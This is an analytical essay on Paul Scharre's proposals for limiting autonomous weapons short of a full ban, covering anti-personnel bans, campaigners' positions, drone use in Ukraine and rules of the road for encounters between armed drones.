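# Paul Scharre's proposals for regulating autonomous weapons without a full ban

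## Scharre's conditions for a workable rule, and why he doubted a full ban

Autonomous weapons, once switched on, select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. Some have existed for decades, mostly as defences against incoming missiles. Since 2014 states have discussed limits on them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (now Stop Killer Robots), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, called for a complete ban in its first years.

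Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the Pentagon group that drafted the official American policy on autonomy in weapons. He has since studied the subject at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington.

In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre illustrated four ways states could limit autonomous weapons: a ban on fully autonomous weapons, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, "rules of the road" for armed robots that meet one another, and a general principle about human judgment in war. In *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare*, a 2024 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, he recommended that governments agree on the minimum human involvement in lethal decisions, ban autonomous weapons that target people, share best practice for testing military AI, secure strict human control over nuclear weapons, and adopt rules of the road for autonomous drones. He no longer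 listed a full ban, and called attempts at one well meaning but "likely futile".

### Degrees of autonomy

Scharre classifies weapons by their freedom to search for and attack targets, not by their intelligence. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks targets that a human has chosen. His example is the HARM (High-speed Anti-Radiation Missile), an American missile that homes in on enemy radars. It has a range of a little over 90 kilometres and stays aloft for about four and a half minutes, so firing it is pointless unless the pilot already knows of a particular radar.

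A supervised autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets itself while a human watches and can stop it. The Aegis system, which defends US Navy ships, works this way in its automatic mode. The crew decides in advance which kinds of threat to engage, and the system shoots down whatever matches. At least thirty countries have similar defences, because a salvo of missiles can arrive faster than people can approve the shots.

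A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets itself, with no human able to intervene. The Israeli Harpy attacks radars, as the HARM missile does, but it is a loitering munition, an expendable weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target. It can search for two and a half hours and cover up to 500 kilometres. The person who launches it decides to destroy any enemy radar in the area, without needing to know where one is. In a Carnegie Council talk about his book *Army of None*, Scharre compared homing missiles to a police dog sent after a fleeing suspect, and fully autonomous weapons to a stray that roams the streets and attacks whomever it likes.

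Weapons like the Harpy are rare, although militaries have been able to build them since at least the 1980s. From 1982 to 1994, the US Navy had a missile that could fly beyond the horizon and search for Soviet ships by itself. It could not reliably tell a warship from a merchant vessel, and if it found no target, the Navy had wasted an expensive missile. A retired officer who had trained on it told Scharre that it was "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". Drones make such searches less wasteful because they can fly home if they find no target.

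### Why some bans have held

Scharre reviewed attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient Indian codes against poisoned arrows to the 2008 convention on cluster munitions. Success seemed to depend on how horrible a weapon appeared, how useful it appeared to armies, and how many states had to cooperate. Nuclear weapons do far more harm than chemical ones, but nuclear powers keep them because they are decisive in war. Gas has some military use, but too little for most states to insist on keeping it. Whether an agreement was legally binding made little difference. In wartime, states held back because they feared an enemy would reply in kind, and they showed less restraint towards enemies who could not, as when Japan used chemical weapons against China, which had none.

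Scharre sees an agreement mainly as a focal point, a line so clear that states can coordinate on it and see when someone has crossed it. He takes the idea from the strategist Thomas Schelling, who observed that "some gas" raises complicated questions about how much, where and under what circumstances, while "no gas" is simple. The European powers kept to "no gas" against one another on the battlefield throughout the Second World War. Britain and Germany also tried to spare each other's cities, but failed. Their bombers were already attacking ships, then military targets on land, so each step towards bombing cities was small. On 24 August 1940, several German crews under orders to avoid cities got lost in the dark and bombed central London by mistake. Britain retaliated against Berlin, and Germany answered with the Blitz.

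Scharre attributes the difference to clarity, since bombing cities was largely ineffective and just as reviled as gas. This may be too quick, because his own theory concerns the usefulness that states perceive, and what air commanders in 1940 expected of bombing may not have matched what it achieved. Still, the wider record supports his explanation. Limits on how militaries may use a weapon, such as the rules on submarines, mostly collapsed in war, while outright prohibitions on expanding bullets, biological weapons and blinding lasers have largely held.

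The land mine and cluster munition treaties are consistent with the rule that simple prohibitions work best, even though both are full of detail, because the detail is in the definitions. In the main text of each, states promise never to use the weapon under any circumstances. Anti-vehicle mines are still legal, including those with anti-handling devices that can kill a person, and Australia made clear when it signed the cluster munitions convention that the treaty did not cover an artillery shell that releases two anti-tank submunitions. Scharre sees an advantage in this approach because people find it easier to stigmatise a weapon when the rule against it sounds absolute.

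Precise wording can also fail while a technology is still changing. A Hague declaration of 1899 banned projectiles filled with gas, so Germany could defend its first large gas attack, at Ypres in the First World War, by pointing out that the gas had come from canisters. The later ban on blinding lasers avoids this problem because it defines the banned lasers by their intended purpose, permanent blinding, and sets no limit on power.

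From this, Scharre drew three conditions for restraint on autonomous weapons. States need a clear focal point, and the simpler the better. The weapon's horror has to outweigh its military usefulness, or states will be tempted to break the rule. States also need enough transparency for each to trust that the others are not secretly building what it has given up. This transparency does not always require inspectors. The 1925 protocol against gas had none, and some weapons, such as warships, are hard to hide.

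This list omits the number of states that must cooperate, although Scharre had stressed it in his history. Scharre and Lamberth later included it in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), where they distinguished a rule's desirability from its feasibility. Desirability depends on the weapon's military value weighed against its horror. Feasibility depends on the rule's clarity, the capacity of states to comply and to verify compliance, and how many of them have to join. Scharre and Lamberth judged military value to be the most important influence on whether states want a rule.

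### A full ban against the conditions

Scharre thought that states could find a reasonably clear line for a full ban. They might distinguish fixed weapons from mobile ones, since the defensive systems now in use either stay in one place or ride on a vehicle with people aboard, who can supervise them and, if necessary, physically disable them. Among mobile weapons, he would separate reusable robotic vehicles from expendable munitions. Otherwise, states would have to distinguish the Harpy from an advanced homing missile, which requires details about how each weapon works and how an army intends to use it. He rejected a line between offensive and defensive weapons, remarking that if states could agree on that difference, they would have banned offensive weapons long ago.

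The ban would then cover reusable robotic vehicles that hunt and attack without human supervision. Loitering munitions would stay legal, on the assumption that armies want some sign of an enemy nearby before they launch one. So this "full ban" would permit the Harpy, the only fully autonomous weapon that Scharre knew to be in use. Like the cluster munitions treaty, it would state a simple prohibition and then make exceptions to it. The exception for loitering munitions also assumes that they are expensive. Scharre had in mind missiles that can cost more than a million dollars each, and a commander has much less reason to hold back the small commercial drones that Russia and Ukraine now use against soldiers and vehicles.

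Any such line also requires states to agree on what they are regulating. In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations, October 2026), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who have both worked on these questions at the Pentagon, say there is no consensus. People use the same terms for a cruise missile that can fly without GPS and for a machine that decides on its own whom to kill. Negotiators in Geneva have only recently agreed on how to characterise the weapons and have not yet defined them.

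The Pentagon's definition, as set out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025), covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. It therefore includes the automatic ship defences that Scharre's version of a ban would exempt. Horowitz and Kahn think it is a mistake to look for a yes-or-no test, since autonomy is a matter of degree and depends partly on how people choose to employ a weapon. If they are right, the clarity condition will be hard to meet, because Schelling's strongest limits were those that were not a matter of degree. Scharre's distinction between fixed and mobile systems avoids part of this problem, but someone would still have to decide whether a given drone was fully autonomous.

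A full ban does worse on the balance between horror and usefulness. Scharre found it hard to see a weapon that hunts radars or warships as inherently immoral, despite the added risk of accidents. Such a weapon is clearly useful where an enemy can jam the radio link to a human operator, and six countries, including the United States, Russia and China, were already developing experimental stealth drones for such places. By 2024 Scharre was writing that the military value of autonomous weapons was "simply too great" for a ban. Earlier in the same essay, he said governments resist a ban because both the value and the harms are still unknown. The two claims are somewhat at odds, but either would make a government slow to sign a ban.

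Transparency is the condition that a full ban fails most badly. A robot that waits for human approval and one that does not may be identical machines. Removing the human takes "a flip of the switch, or perhaps a software patch". Other states could not verify in peacetime that nobody had prepared the patch, and after an attack they might not be able to tell whether a person had approved the target. Scharre expected that even governments that sincerely wanted restraint would quickly abandon it under the pressure of war.

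Events since 2018 support Scharre's point about the temptation. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, humans remain involved in the operation of some current weapons "just as a software choice". In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, a March 2026 interview, Horowitz described Ukrainian weapons that can finish an attack alone if jamming cuts the link in the last kilometre, and called this a necessity for armies that face heavy jamming. If a human picked the target before the link failed, such a weapon is still semi-autonomous in Scharre's terms. Letting the weapon pick its own target would be a small further step. The Ukrainian company Saker claimed in 2023 that its drone had already done this, though Scharre noted that nobody had independently confirmed the claim.

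Scharre also doubted that a ban was politically feasible. Great powers had led most earlier attempts to restrict weapons, but this one came from campaigners and 22 states, none of them a major military power. He suspected that most of those states wanted to constrain stronger ones. CNAS's *We're Losing Our Chance to Regulate Killer Robots* (2017) had already described a binding treaty as "almost inconceivable" because any CCW member could veto it. Scharre also found no case in which fear for civilians had led to a successful ban on a weapon not yet in use. He thought the worst outcome would be a ban that disarmed only the states that respect the law. Reviewers of the book said little about these policy arguments; Defense.info's *Army of None* (2018) mostly restates his factors behind successful bans.

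### The campaign's answers

Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, the organisation that coordinated the campaign, told Scharre that it was "not a wise campaign strategy" to begin with a definition. A definition determines which weapons are covered, so negotiators who start with one soon find themselves discussing exceptions. The states that banned land mines and cluster munitions defined those weapons at the end, after they had accepted the principle. Scharre replies that everyone already knew roughly what a land mine was. The campaign believes that states have since reached a similar understanding of autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary General* (2024) describes a broad understanding among states of what the weapons are. Two years later, Horowitz and Kahn make that look optimistic, although there is now an agreed characterisation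 in Geneva, which there was not in 2018.

Goose conceded that some countries would stay outside a treaty, but he was counting on stigma to influence them. "You have to create this stigma that you don't cross the line," he said. Human Rights Watch (2020) makes the same case from experience with earlier treaties and extends it to armed groups. Scharre replies that dictators use chemical weapons despite the heavy stigma. This reply is weak by his own standards, because he lists the Chemical Weapons Convention as generally successful, with some exceptions, and Scharre and Lamberth accept that few agreements are never violated. A ban on autonomous weapons that only a handful of outcast regimes broke would be a considerable achievement. Stigma is less effective against a major power that changes its software in secret, because other states cannot shame it for a breach they cannot detect.

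Scharre also complained that supporters of a ban had given leading military powers no strategic reason to want one. Sauer (2016) had offered a reason in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*, two years before Scharre's book came out. He argued that as long as nobody has the weapons, a verifiable ban benefits every side by preventing an arms race and removing the danger that opposing machines, reacting to each other at speed, turn a crisis into a war. Sauer acknowledged the problem of the software switch and said that verification would need "creative arms control solutions", but he had none to offer, so much of his argument depends on a method that he could not supply. If the CCW failed, he wanted like-minded states to continue elsewhere, as Canada and others had done over land mines, and he thought a social taboo might come before a treaty.

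Jody Williams, who had campaigned against land mines, also argued to Scharre that there is no military need for fully autonomous weapons if they do not exist, and that those who build them create the need. Scharre largely agreed. He wrote that the main reason for building them seemed to be the assumption that others might.

Some supporters of a ban reject the approach of asking what states will tolerate. In *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, O'Connell, a lawyer, argues that the rules protecting human life rest on fixed moral principles and that governments may not reinterpret those rules to fit a new weapon. On this view, a prediction that some states will cheat is no reason to make the weapon lawful. She argues that even the programmers of a learning system cannot foresee what it will decide, so the law must treat such a weapon as potentially indiscriminate. Even a predictable machine, she adds,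 would lack a conscience, and respect for human dignity requires a person to be present at the decision to kill.

The argument about learning systems applies to only some of the weapons a full ban would prohibit. The autonomous weapons Scharre describes use fairly simple methods to recognise targets, and a radar-hunting munition need not learn anything in flight. The argument from dignity is harder to answer, but it concerns the killing of people and hardly applies to an attack on an unoccupied radar.

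### What the campaign asks for now

The campaign Stop Killer Robots no longer asks for a full ban. Its *Frequently asked questions* calls for a treaty that both prohibits and regulates, "rather than a full 'ban'", because it considers a mixture broader in scope and able to deal with more of the problems. The treaty described in the campaign's *Our policies* would prohibit weapons that do not allow for "meaningful human control", the campaign's phrase for the human role it wants in any use of force. One example is a weapon whose running time or area of operation nobody can limit. The treaty would also prohibit every autonomous weapon that targets people, even one under human control. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal if their users understood the weapon and the setting in which they meant to use it.

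This change took some years. Stop Killer Robots had already based its proposed treaty on meaningful human control in *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019). By 2021, in its policymakers' guide *Stopping Killer Robots*, the campaign was urging governments to prohibit systems designed to target humans and to regulate others. Scharre nevertheless described it in 2024 as seeking a treaty to ban autonomous weapons. He closed his essay by dismissing a "simplistic and misleading choice" between a total ban and no restrictions, a choice the campaign had abandoned at least two years earlier.

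Scharre and the campaign now agree on a good deal. Both want to forbid autonomous weapons that target people. For other autonomous weapons, the campaign proposes limits on time and area that resemble those in Scharre's principle of human judgment. But the campaign insists on a binding treaty, while Scharre would also accept a political declaration. The campaign's policy pages have no counterpart to his rules of the road.

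It is debatable how much the campaign has given up. Sauer regarded meaningful human control and a ban on autonomous weapons as two aspects of the same thing, and O'Connell holds that the strict human control she favours "amounts to a ban". A prohibition on every weapon without meaningful human control could therefore be close to the old demand. It would also bring back the problem of clarity. Scharre thought the phrase hopelessly vague in 2018, and according to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), the word "meaningful" has caused much of the deadlock since. The campaign's proposed ban on weapons that target people does not depend on that word, because it would apply however much control a human had.

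## A ban on autonomous weapons that target people

Scharre was more hopeful about a narrower ban, covering only anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which target people rather than vehicles, radars or other objects. It would prohibit a drone that hunted for soldiers by itself but not one that hunted for tanks. He summed up the rule as "let machines target machines; let people target people", paraphrasing John Canning, a US Navy engineer. Armies could still send a guided weapon after a particular person, such as a terrorist leader, because a human would have chosen the target.

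### What counts as targeting people

In 2018 Scharre knew of no equivalents of homing missiles or automatic ship defences that targeted people, so he expected this ban to need few of the exceptions that complicate a full ban. The closest case he discussed was a South Korean sentry gun, which would comply as long as a person approved the shots.

Scharre may have overlooked land mines. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, has called for a similar ban since 2021. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) classes land mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, because a sensor sets them off and nobody chooses the victim. By that definition, the ban would cover anti-personnel mines, and any state that still relied on them would ask for an exception.

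States would also have to settle what it means to target a person. A drone programmed to attack motorcycles formally targets an object, but it would kill the rider. Scharre's version of the rule doesn't address this. The ICRC would resolve most of the problem by restricting all other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. It gives the example of soldiers taking over utility trucks: a weapon meant to attack those trucks could easily strike similar ones carrying civilians away from the fighting. Without such a limit, an army could still attack people by programming weapons to target the things they ride or carry.

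### Why machines that hunt people seem worse

Scharre thought the public would find autonomous weapons that target people horrific, partly because they evoke an old fear of machines rising up against their makers. He also had practical reasons for singling them out. If a weapon that attacks tanks malfunctions, the crew can climb out and get away, but "a person can't stop being human". Someone who wanted to massacre civilians would also have much more use for a machine that targets people than for one that targets radars.

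In his 2024 essay, Scharre put more emphasis on mistakes in identifying targets. Many fighters don't wear uniforms, and even humans struggle to tell them from civilians. It would be much harder for an algorithm to determine whether a man with a rifle is a combatant or a farmer protecting his land, or whether a soldier is surrendering or pretending to.

According to the ICRC, a soldier surrendering by laying down his rifle and raising his hands may look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder the rifle and fire. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since France and Belgium take it as surrender, while Canada and the United States take it as a request to talk. A soldier who is hit and can no longer fight becomes protected within seconds, possibly long after the weapon was launched. If an army used such weapons in swarms, some would probably strike soldiers whom others had already wounded. The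 ICRC thinks this could violate the rule against fighting in a way that leaves no survivors.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell is less worried about mistakes than about weapons that work as intended. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he describes a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range. A shipping container could hold a million of them. Since none would need a pilot, one user could launch them all at once, with instructions to kill every male aged 12 to 60 in a city or every member of an ethnic group. Russell admits the scenario is speculative, but he regards such weapons as cheap weapons of mass destruction.

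Scharre had complained that campaigners gave the major powers no strategic reason for restraint. Russell's argument gives them one, and he chose it to appeal to national self-interest. His precedent is President Nixon, who renounced biological weapons in 1969 after becoming convinced that they would reduce American security. The argument also suits an anti-personnel ban better than a full one, because nobody could use a radar-hunting missile to kill all the men in a city. It has not persuaded the governments that matter most. When Russell presented it to diplomats in Geneva in 2015, the Cuban, Pakistani and Venezuelan ambassadors welcomed it, but the American and British delegations were displeased.

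Governments could also use these weapons against their own citizens. In Future of Life Institute's *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020), a podcast interview, Scharre pointed out that dictators have sometimes fallen because their security forces refused to fire on crowds, as happened in parts of the Eastern Bloc at the end of the Cold War. A machine would not refuse, which is a good reason to want these weapons not to exist. But a treaty that covered only their use in war would not solve this problem.

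### Military value and the war in Ukraine

Scharre's case depends heavily on the claim that armies would lose little under such a ban. In 2018 he thought that speed and jamming, the two main reasons to remove human control from a weapon, mattered little against people. Human wave attacks have not been effective since the invention of the machine gun, and keeping a person in charge of a sentry gun would add a delay of about half a second. He expected jamming to matter most early in a war, when armies would be attacking radars, missile launchers, aircraft and ships.

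The war in Ukraine has not followed this pattern. Scharre wrote in 2024 that both sides use small drones against soldiers as well as vehicles, and that both jam the drones' control links and track down their pilots. He added that these drones, then remotely controlled, could be upgraded to keep working when jammed. A few pages later he concluded that the harm from anti-personnel autonomous weapons "far exceeds their military value", without explaining how this fits with his account of Ukraine.

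The ban may still be workable because it would leave armies one important remedy for jamming. A drone can resist jamming without choosing its own target. The Ukrainian weapons that Horowitz described, which finish an attack after losing contact with the pilot, would stay legal if the pilot had already picked the soldier. The ICRC agrees that locking on to a target set in advance does not make a weapon autonomous.

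Militaries that accepted the ban would lose the ability to send drones beyond the range of their communications link to look for soldiers, and they would need more pilots. Scharre's case seems weakest on the need for pilots, because his half-second figure covers only the time a human takes, and a drone pilot is also a trained person whom the enemy is trying to kill. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre put the number of drones on the front lines in Ukraine at "certainly tens of thousands". An army that could launch many of them with one operator would have a large advantage.

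Public evidence suggests that people still choose most targets. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that the drones in Ukraine are mostly remotely controlled and do not work together as swarms. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), which draws on interviews with members of the Ukrainian armed forces and others, describes the cheap drones now reshaping the war as semi-autonomous and finds that drone autonomy is improving but "still requires significant pilot involvement". The ICRC says militaries typically use autonomous weapons only against things like missiles, radars and warships, but warns that the range of targets is widening.

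Claims to the contrary include the Ukrainian company Saker's unconfirmed statement about its own drone and a UN panel's report that drones such as the Turkish Kargu-2 had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. Russell treats the panel's report as proof that fully autonomous weapons are already in use. The panel is less definite in the passage that Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* quotes. It says that the weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but it groups several kinds of drone and munition together and does not identify a strike in which the machine chose the person. Even the Future of Life Institute, which helped fund a film by Russell warning about these weapons, acknowledged in its *AWS Guide for Diplomats* (2024) that independently verified accounts of their use were limited.

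The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence of restraint, because a breach of this ban would be as hard for outsiders to detect as a breach of a full ban. Scharre conceded in 2018 that nobody could stop terrorists from building crude weapons at home, but he was relying on mass production being hard to hide. He also thought that a few small violations would not push other states into breaking the ban if the weapons had little military value.

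The first of these hopes looks weaker now because Russia and Ukraine already field small armed drones in great numbers. High drone production is therefore no longer a sign that a government is preparing to break the rule, and a government that wanted to break it might only need to load different software onto its drones. A factory making millions of Russell's miniature killer drones would still stand out.

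### The precedent of land mines

The treaty against anti-personnel mines is the nearest precedent. The laws of war had long allowed mines if armies marked and recorded their minefields. But as Scharre explained in the Future of Life Institute interview, many armies scattered them from the air, and millions stayed in the ground after the fighting ended. Campaigners decided that if armies would not take the precautions, states had to ban the weapon. Scharre called the same argument about autonomous weapons "pretty reasonable and defensible", although he did not say that he shared it. The ICRC also relies on this history as evidence that states are willing to forbid a weapon aimed at people while keeping a similar one aimed at vehicles.

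But the Mine Ban Treaty became a less encouraging precedent in 2025, when Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, announced that they were leaving it, and Ukraine said it was suspending its obligations. Russia had never joined. Scharre's theory would predict this, because if fear of reciprocity sustains restraint, a country gains little by giving up a weapon that its likely enemy uses anyway.

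The withdrawals do not show that every such ban fails under threat. The states that left did so openly, and more than 150 others stayed, though few of those expect a Russian invasion. Mines are also useful to a small country defending a long land border. If anti-personnel autonomous weapons are of as little military use as Scharre believes, states would have less reason to abandon a ban on them. If the war in Ukraine proves him wrong, the countries nearest Russia would probably be the first to leave, or would never sign.

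### A permanent ban or a moratorium

In 2021, the ICRC recommended a binding treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people. Its reasons were both ethical and legal, and included protecting civilians and soldiers who can no longer fight. The 2026 paper limits its scope to legal arguments, which military lawyers may find easier to accept. It also recommends that states act before the weapons are developed, as they did with blinding lasers. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric called for a treaty prohibiting anti-personnel autonomous weapons and those whose effects the operator cannot predict.

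Scharre has also supported a more cautious version of this ban. In 2019 he wrote *A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation* with the roboticist Ronald Arkin, Russell and several others, a group that included both supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons. They proposed that states consider a five-year, renewable moratorium on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. They disagreed strongly about a full ban, so their agreement on this proposal is some evidence that drawing the line at weapons that target people is a natural compromise.

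The philosopher Zając (2022) reached a similar position in *Beyond Deadlock*. He opposes a full ban, but he counts a moratorium on targeting people among the "low hanging fruit", the rules he thinks nearly every state could accept. His list also includes a ban on autonomous weapons with nuclear arms and a moratorium on letting weapons learn during combat. Under the moratorium on targeting people, autonomous weapons could attack only what a commander had marked or what is military by nature. Zając argues that armies would still gain most of the advantage of autonomy by attacking equipment, and would avoid the public relations disaster of a machine shooting someone who was trying to surrender. He thinks it immoral for campaigners to delay such rules in the hope of winning a full ban.

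Zając prefers a moratorium because nobody knows whether machines will eventually learn to follow the laws of war. That is a reasonable response to the concern that autonomous weapons make mistakes, which may weaken as the software improves. It does not address Russell's concern about swarms, which would become more dangerous as they became more accurate. A moratorium is also a weaker focal point than a permanent ban. States would have to renegotiate it every few years, and each would have a reason to keep its software ready in case the others didn't renew.

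Russell also describes a 2019 discussion at the home of the physicist Max Tegmark, where advocates and opponents considered setting a minimum weight and explosive payload for autonomous weapons. This would rule out tiny anti-personnel weapons while allowing autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. The model was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles below 400 grams. According to Russell, states still roughly observe it.

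One advantage of a size limit is that inspectors can weigh a drone but cannot easily see what its software will do. Russell thought a limit was better than nothing, but he feared that it would in effect concede that machines may decide whom to kill, and that manufacturers would keep pushing against it. It would also do little for soldiers in Ukraine, where a drone large enough to carry a useful warhead might well be above the limit.

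### Objections from both sides

People who want stricter rules can object that attacks on crewed vehicles kill people too. An autonomous weapon that destroys a troop carrier may kill ten soldiers whom no human selected, and Canning's rule would allow it. Scharre's remark about climbing out of a tank applies only to a crew that knows an attack is coming. O'Connell believes that human dignity requires a person to be present at the decision to kill, and that belief gives no reason to make an exception for people inside a vehicle. Zając accepts that, under his moratorium, autonomous weapons would still sometimes kill people directly.

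The distinction is easier to defend on practical grounds. Tanks are easy to identify, and civilians seldom travel in them. Zając argues that most military vehicles and aircraft either remain lawful targets after the people inside have surrendered or lost consciousness, or, like warships, surrender in ways that a machine can recognise. The weapon would therefore not have to judge the condition of each person aboard, which makes it easier for an army to obey the law.

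Opponents of a ban worry that it would forbid weapons that kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. American and British delegates in Geneva have argued that automatic target identification can make attacks faster and more accurate. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Scharre compared this argument to the case for self-driving cars: if machines someday make fewer mistakes than people, we should use them. He also mentioned the harm that killing does to soldiers, including post-traumatic stress and suicide. But he thought that soldiers who have to weigh an enemy's life may hold back some of the worst violence in war.

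Russell replies that people who argue from precision assume armies would use autonomous weapons much as they now use remotely piloted drones. If armies used them more often, or if less scrupulous groups acquired them, more civilians could die even if each strike were more accurate. In *Army of None*, Scharre answered that people confuse the benefits of automation with the benefits of removing the human. An army can have better sensors and guidance and still ask a person to approve the target, as long as that person can communicate with the weapon. Scharre allowed that an autonomous weapon might sometimes be the more humane choice when the link is down, and gave the example of a hostage rescue. An anti-personnel ban would forbid using the weapon against the hostage-takers.

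## Rules of the road for encounters between autonomous systems

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would still allow armed drones to attack ships, aircraft and one another. Rival forces often meet in places like the South China Sea and the Black Sea, and Scharre worries that machines could start shooting there before any government has decided to fight. A full ban would remove most of these machines, but he does not expect one to hold.

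For now, governments rely on human judgment in such encounters. A navy can tell a captain to defend the ship without starting a war. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that people can work with guidance that vague, but he was not confident that AI systems could. Machines may also react faster than people can intervene. Trading algorithms have set off sudden stock market crashes, and exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too sharply. Scharre fears that autonomous weapons could set off a "flash war" in a similar way, with no equivalent mechanism to halt it.

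In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Horowitz and Scharre describe two further dangers. If a drone fires on a government's forces, that government may not know whether its rival intended the attack. And if the drone has lost contact with its operators, they cannot recall it, even after their leaders agree to a ceasefire.

### The proposal of 2018

In *Army of None*, Scharre suggested a code of conduct that would not be legally binding. Under his two sample rules, robotic vehicles should not fire unless fired on, and any return fire must be limited, discriminating and proportionate.

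Scharre thinks states would follow rules of the road out of self-interest. Horowitz and Scharre compare a state that announces its rules to a driver who says he will keep to the right and suggests that everyone else do the same. A country could declare that its drones will never fire first but will fire back. If its rivals adopted the same "shoot-second posture", no drone would open fire unless something went wrong. The older rule against refusing surrender is also self-enforcing, because an army that breaks it gives its enemies a reason to fight to the death.

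The comparison with driving is too optimistic. A driver gains nothing by swerving into oncoming traffic, whereas a boat that shoots first may sink its opponent before it can fire back. States will follow the rule without outside enforcement only if they fear the consequences of shooting first more than they value the advantage it gives them. In peacetime they usually do, since sinking one drone achieves little and could start a war.

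In a full war, shooting first would again be an advantage, and Scharre expects the rules to break down, as most limits on the use of weapons have. In Carnegie Council's *AI & Warfare* (2024), he recalled that the United States declared unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. He accepts this because the rules are meant only to stop a crisis from becoming a war.

The rule against firing first fits Scharre's own conditions well because it is clear, a peacetime navy gives up little by following it, and only the few states whose forces regularly encounter each other have to adopt it.

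### An invented encounter in a disputed strait

Suppose two countries claim the same strait, and each patrols it with an armed, uncrewed boat. Jamming has cut both boats off from their headquarters. As they pass, the northern boat's radar tracks the southern boat to avoid a collision. The southern boat's software misreads the signal as a missile system targeting it.

Without rules, the southern navy may have programmed its boat to shoot as soon as an attack seems imminent. The boat fires a missile and damages the northern boat, which fires back at every southern vessel in range, including a crewed coastguard ship. Sailors die within two minutes. Each government receives a recording of the other side's boat shooting, but doesn't know whether the other government intended the attack.

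Under Scharre's rules, a radar signal does not count as a shot, so the southern boat holds its fire and moves away, which leaves the northern boat with nothing to respond to. When the radio link returns, officers on the two sides can ask each other about the radar.

A different sensor error would defeat the rules. If floating debris struck the southern boat and its software reported gunfire, the rules would allow it to shoot back. The northern boat would then be under real fire and could shoot back too. Both boats would have followed the rules, based on their software's readings. The limit on return fire would probably save the coastguard ship, but the two boats might keep exchanging short bursts until one sank. The navies could program their boats to wait until two independent sensors confirmed an attack, though this would give a real attacker more time.

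Adversaries could also exploit the rules deliberately. A militia that wanted a war could hide near the northern boat and shoot at the southern one. The northern government could also order its boat to ram the other, knowing that the southern boat would not respond with gunfire. Scharre conceded that clever adversaries could manipulate any set of rules, but replied that the rules are for states that want to control escalation. That reply does not address the militia, which could draw two governments into a fight neither wanted.

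### From a code of conduct to an incidents agreement

Scharre supported the idea in 2024 with two incidents. In 2019, Iranian air defences shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone over the Strait of Hormuz. In March 2023, a Russian fighter jet interfered with an American MQ-9 Reaper over the Black Sea and caused it to crash. People controlled both drones remotely, so a human decided how to respond. Scharre warned that a future drone programmed to fire back would do so without a human decision.

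Scharre's sample rules would have had different effects in the two cases. Iran fired first in 2019, so the rules would have allowed an armed drone to shoot back and could only have limited how it did so. The Russian pilot brought down the Reaper without shooting at it, so an autonomous Reaper that followed the rules would have held its fire and still crashed. Holding fire is good if the aim is to avoid a war, but it would also teach a rival that it can destroy drones at little risk as long as it does not shoot.

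A broader agreement could deal with this kind of harassment. Scharre's model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after negotiations that began in 1967. It regulated dangerous manoeuvres and harassment, gave the two navies ways to signal what their vessels were doing, and provided for regular consultation. Scharre credits it with reducing unplanned incidents between the navies.

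In 2021, Horowitz and Scharre sketched an "international autonomous incidents agreement" along these lines. They presented it as one of several possible confidence-building measures, which are steps states take to prevent accidental war, such as hotlines and advance notice. Besides setting rules of behaviour, the agreement could require states to share information about drones they send to disputed areas and to set up a hotline for incidents. Horowitz and Scharre were then offering ideas for discussion, but by 2024 Scharre was recommending such an agreement.

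Kahn (2023), in *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare*, focused more on what happens after an accident. She argued that states have no established procedure for an incident in which no human on the scene made the decision, and that they need one that lets both sides back down. Such a procedure would be useful even where the agreement's rules of behaviour had failed. In the invented strait, it could stop the fight between the boats from spreading to the two navies.

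Horowitz and Scharre also considered marking drones, for instance with lights or radio signals, to show how autonomous they are. But a state might lie about this, and even operators have sometimes misunderstood what their own systems would do. Another idea was to keep autonomous systems out of certain areas. States would find this hardest to accept in the most dangerous places, because withdrawing from disputed waters can look like giving up a claim to them.

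The record of similar agreements is mixed. In 1998 and 2014, the United States and China signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air, yet incidents continued. Border agreements between India and China did not prevent deadly fighting in 2020, but both sides generally avoided using firearms, as the agreements required. Horowitz and Scharre think this probably reduced deaths. The example is encouraging for Scharre because a simple limit on shooting held during a violent confrontation.

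### Human captains and secret software

The 1972 agreement relied on naval officers, who could use their judgment about what counted as harassment. An agreement on autonomous systems would depend on software that each state keeps secret from its rivals. Before a boat left port, somebody would have to define "proportionate" in that software as a number of rounds or a time limit.

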